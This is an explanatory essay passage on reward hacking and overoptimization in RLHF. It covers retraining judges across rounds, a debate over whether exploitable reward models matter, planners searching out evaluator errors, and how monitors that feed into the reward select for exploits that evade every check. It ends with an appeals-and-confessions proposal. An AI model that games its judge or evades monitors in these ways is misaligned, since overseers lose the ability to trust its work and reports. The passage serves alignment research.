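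The guarantee could cover the judge's errors and the labellers' errors together, because the angle is measured from the true reward. But a developer needs an upper limit on that angle, and nobody knows how to establish one for a language model. An estimate based on human comparisons would measure only how far the judge was from the labellers, so it would miss any error they shared.

### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

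Fresh labels limit optimization and also correct the judge on the answers the policy has started to write. In each of four rounds, Wolf and colleagues had the latest policy write two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on those labels. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps of PPO.

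For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round. The formula from Gao and colleagues for splitting a fixed distance into several rounds also predicts smaller gains from each added round. With β = 0.2 and d = 10, a second round adds 1.39 to the gold score, a third 0.81, a fourth 0.58 and a fifth 0.45.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, which included using only the newest comparisons. The drawback is that the fourth reward model must be trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000.

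The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original policy in every round was reliable, though it limited how far optimization could go. Policies that started from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Correcting the judge may therefore not be enough to undo behavior that an earlier judge rewarded.

This method reduces H − J and leaves V − H alone, so it would not correct a trick that the labellers approve of.

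### Is a hackable judge merely inefficient?

One objection to FAR.AI's 2023 essay on vulnerable machine learning systems is that RLHF already tolerates a reward model that can be exploited. When the policy finds an exploit, the exploit shows up in the answers that people label next. If they recognize it, the next reward model scores such answers lower. The reward model only has to be right about answers close to those the policy currently writes, and each batch of labels lets developers optimize a little further.

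On this view, poor robustness does little harm beyond increasing the number of labels needed for training. Critics add that larger models seem to learn from fewer labels, so the problem should shrink as models grow. Reward hacking also appears in models too weak to be dangerous. Companies have a commercial reason to fix it, because a policy that exploits its judge is a bad product.

Defenders of the essay accept much of this for ordinary RLHF. At worst, they say, the policy would jump from one exploit to another and never become useful, which would probably not be dangerous. But they dispute how many labels it would take to prevent this. Suppose a judge overrates answers that contain any of 20 stock phrases. If one label per phrase teaches the judge to ignore it, 20 labels are enough, but if the judge has to see every combination of phrases separately, it needs about a million. Deliberate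 adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, and the defenders see no reason why the accidental version in RLHF should work better.

They also doubt that the current trend will last. RLHF may need few labels today because it mostly brings out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. Teaching a model to outperform every person at a task could take far more optimization, and people might not be able to label answers quickly enough. The critics answer that a model may need superhuman ability to predict the writing of many different experts. If so, bringing out existing abilities could be enough even for superhuman performance.

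Another disagreement is about what happens after developers correct an exploit. Training might remove the behavior that fooled the judge, or it might make that behavior harder to detect. The critics doubt that occasional exploits have much lasting effect. The policies that failed to recover in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues are some reason for concern, but those were small models, and their lower gold scores don't show that they learned to deceive.

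Developers could train a policy against the current judge, label its answers, then discard it and restart from the last checkpoint with a corrected judge. The policy they kept would never have been rewarded for the exploits that labellers caught. This would take more computing power, and the extra amount would be a useful measure of how much the judge's weakness matters.

The essay's defenders have their strongest case where people cannot judge the outputs. A new label corrects an exploit only if the labeller recognizes it, and there may be nobody who can do that for a very long proof or a large program. Scalable oversight might help if the policy could not also exploit the models that assist the labellers.

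The critics could extend their position to such cases by letting labellers answer "I don't know". A judge could learn to predict this answer and send the output to a slower process, such as a debate between models. The judge would then have to recognize when it couldn't score an output reliably, which is easier than finding the right score. Researchers haven't solved that task either, and the Auditor that Beigi and colleagues trained was poor at detecting some kinds of cheating it had not seen.

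Both sides agree that the people supplying the labels must be hard to fool. The critics' argument therefore shows that H − J may be manageable where V − H is already small. The argument also depends on developers having time to correct mistakes. If a single bad output could do irreversible damage, training the judge on that output afterwards would be too late. The critics grant that a reliably correct judge would be valuable as a filter in such cases.

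### Must an agent search for its evaluator's mistakes?

Training is a search for high scores, but an agent can also run one each time it makes a decision. Suppose an agent considers many plans, has an evaluator estimate how many diamonds each would produce, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. If five plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winning plan is overrated by about 1.2 on average. With a million such plans, it is overrated by about 4.9. Real evaluators could make much larger errors. For example, if the evaluator is a person or a model of one, some plan might contain an argument that leads the evaluator to give it an absurdly high rating.

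Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should stop looking for an evaluator that can withstand a search for its flaws and instead build agents that don't run such a search. A student who wants to understand physics has no reason to look for ways to fool herself into thinking she does, while a student who wants only her teacher's approval has a reason to look for ways to fool the teacher. Similarly, an agent whose goal was to make diamonds would avoid plans that merely tricked its own evaluation, since those plans would produce fewer diamonds. Its idea of a diamond could be imperfect, as long as nothing was searching for the flaws in that idea.

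Others reply that any strong planner runs this search, whatever its designers intend. KataGo, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network overrates a strange position, the search will favor moves that lead to it, because nothing in the program distinguishes an overrated position from a good one. Even if training corrects the errors that a planner can reach in its training environment, new circumstances in deployment can bring others within reach.

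The response is that an agent that can reflect on its own thinking can also choose how to search. It could foresee that ranking a million strange plans would mostly turn up mistakes, and spend the time improving a method that already works instead. This is plausible for errors the agent would recognize. People do something similar when they distrust an offer that looks too good.

The argument is less convincing when the goal itself is wrong. Suppose labellers mistook some photographs of diamonds for real ones and rewarded the agent for producing them. The agent might then come to value photographs too, and reflection would give it no reason to stop. Even with a nearly correct goal, the agent would have to decide whether slightly impure diamonds counted if they were cheaper to make, and a long series of such decisions could take it far from what its designers meant.

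The proposal concerns how a trained agent makes decisions, and its supporters do not claim that it solves the problem of training one. It could remove the need for an evaluator that is robust to the agent's own planning. Developers would still have to give the agent the right goal, and if they tried to do this with RL on a judge's scores, errors in either H − J or V − H could end up in the goal.

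### When monitors become part of the reward

Developers often respond to reward hacking by adding checks, such as a second judge or a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. If a check affects the reward, the policy is optimized against it too. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of exploits, and so together miss only 0.1%. Training penalizes the exploits they catch and rewards the ones they miss, so the remaining exploits are increasingly those that get past all three. A monitor that only alerts people faces less of this pressure, as do the auditing tools that FAR.AI rated.

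A proposal from August 2026 treats overoptimization as a problem of institutional design. Its premise is that a policy can get as many scores from the judge as training allows, while the judge's information about what people want comes from a limited supply of labels. Training the judge against the policy does not add to that information. The proposal therefore places the judge within something like a legal system, including appeals, confessions and higher courts.

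Appeals would give a policy an alternative to cheating when a task is impossible. If a file it needs is missing, it could report this with evidence and state the probability that a higher judge will agree. Its reward for the appeal would depend on

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. For an appeal with a 30% chance of success, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming 90% gives 0.57. The policy does best by stating its honest estimate.

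After each task, the policy would also report any shortcuts it had taken and earn a separate reward for an accurate report. Developers would have to keep this reward from affecting how the policy does the task, or the policy might cheat to have something to report. The judge would keep a record of past exploits, and a more powerful judge, or eventually a person, would settle disputes. Random audits would include cases where both the judge and the policy reported no cheating.

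These measures reduce different errors. A record of exploits helps the judge recognize tricks that people have already rejected, which reduces H − J. Successful appeals can expose a broken test or an impossible task, which brings the label standard closer to true value. Audits can do either, depending on how much the auditors can see. But the highest judge can also be wrong, and its verdicts feed back into training. The full design is untested, and a judge rewarded for finding faults might reject good work.

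The proposal would reduce the pressure at the last stage by not releasing the model trained with RL. Developers would use that model only to generate attempts at tasks, then label each attempt with its result and whether it involved cheating. They would train a new model to imitate attempts that fit a given description, then ask it for successful attempts that don't involve cheating. The new model would learn to match its examples rather than to maximize a reward. But any exploit that escaped every check would be labelled as honest, and the new model would learn to imitate it.
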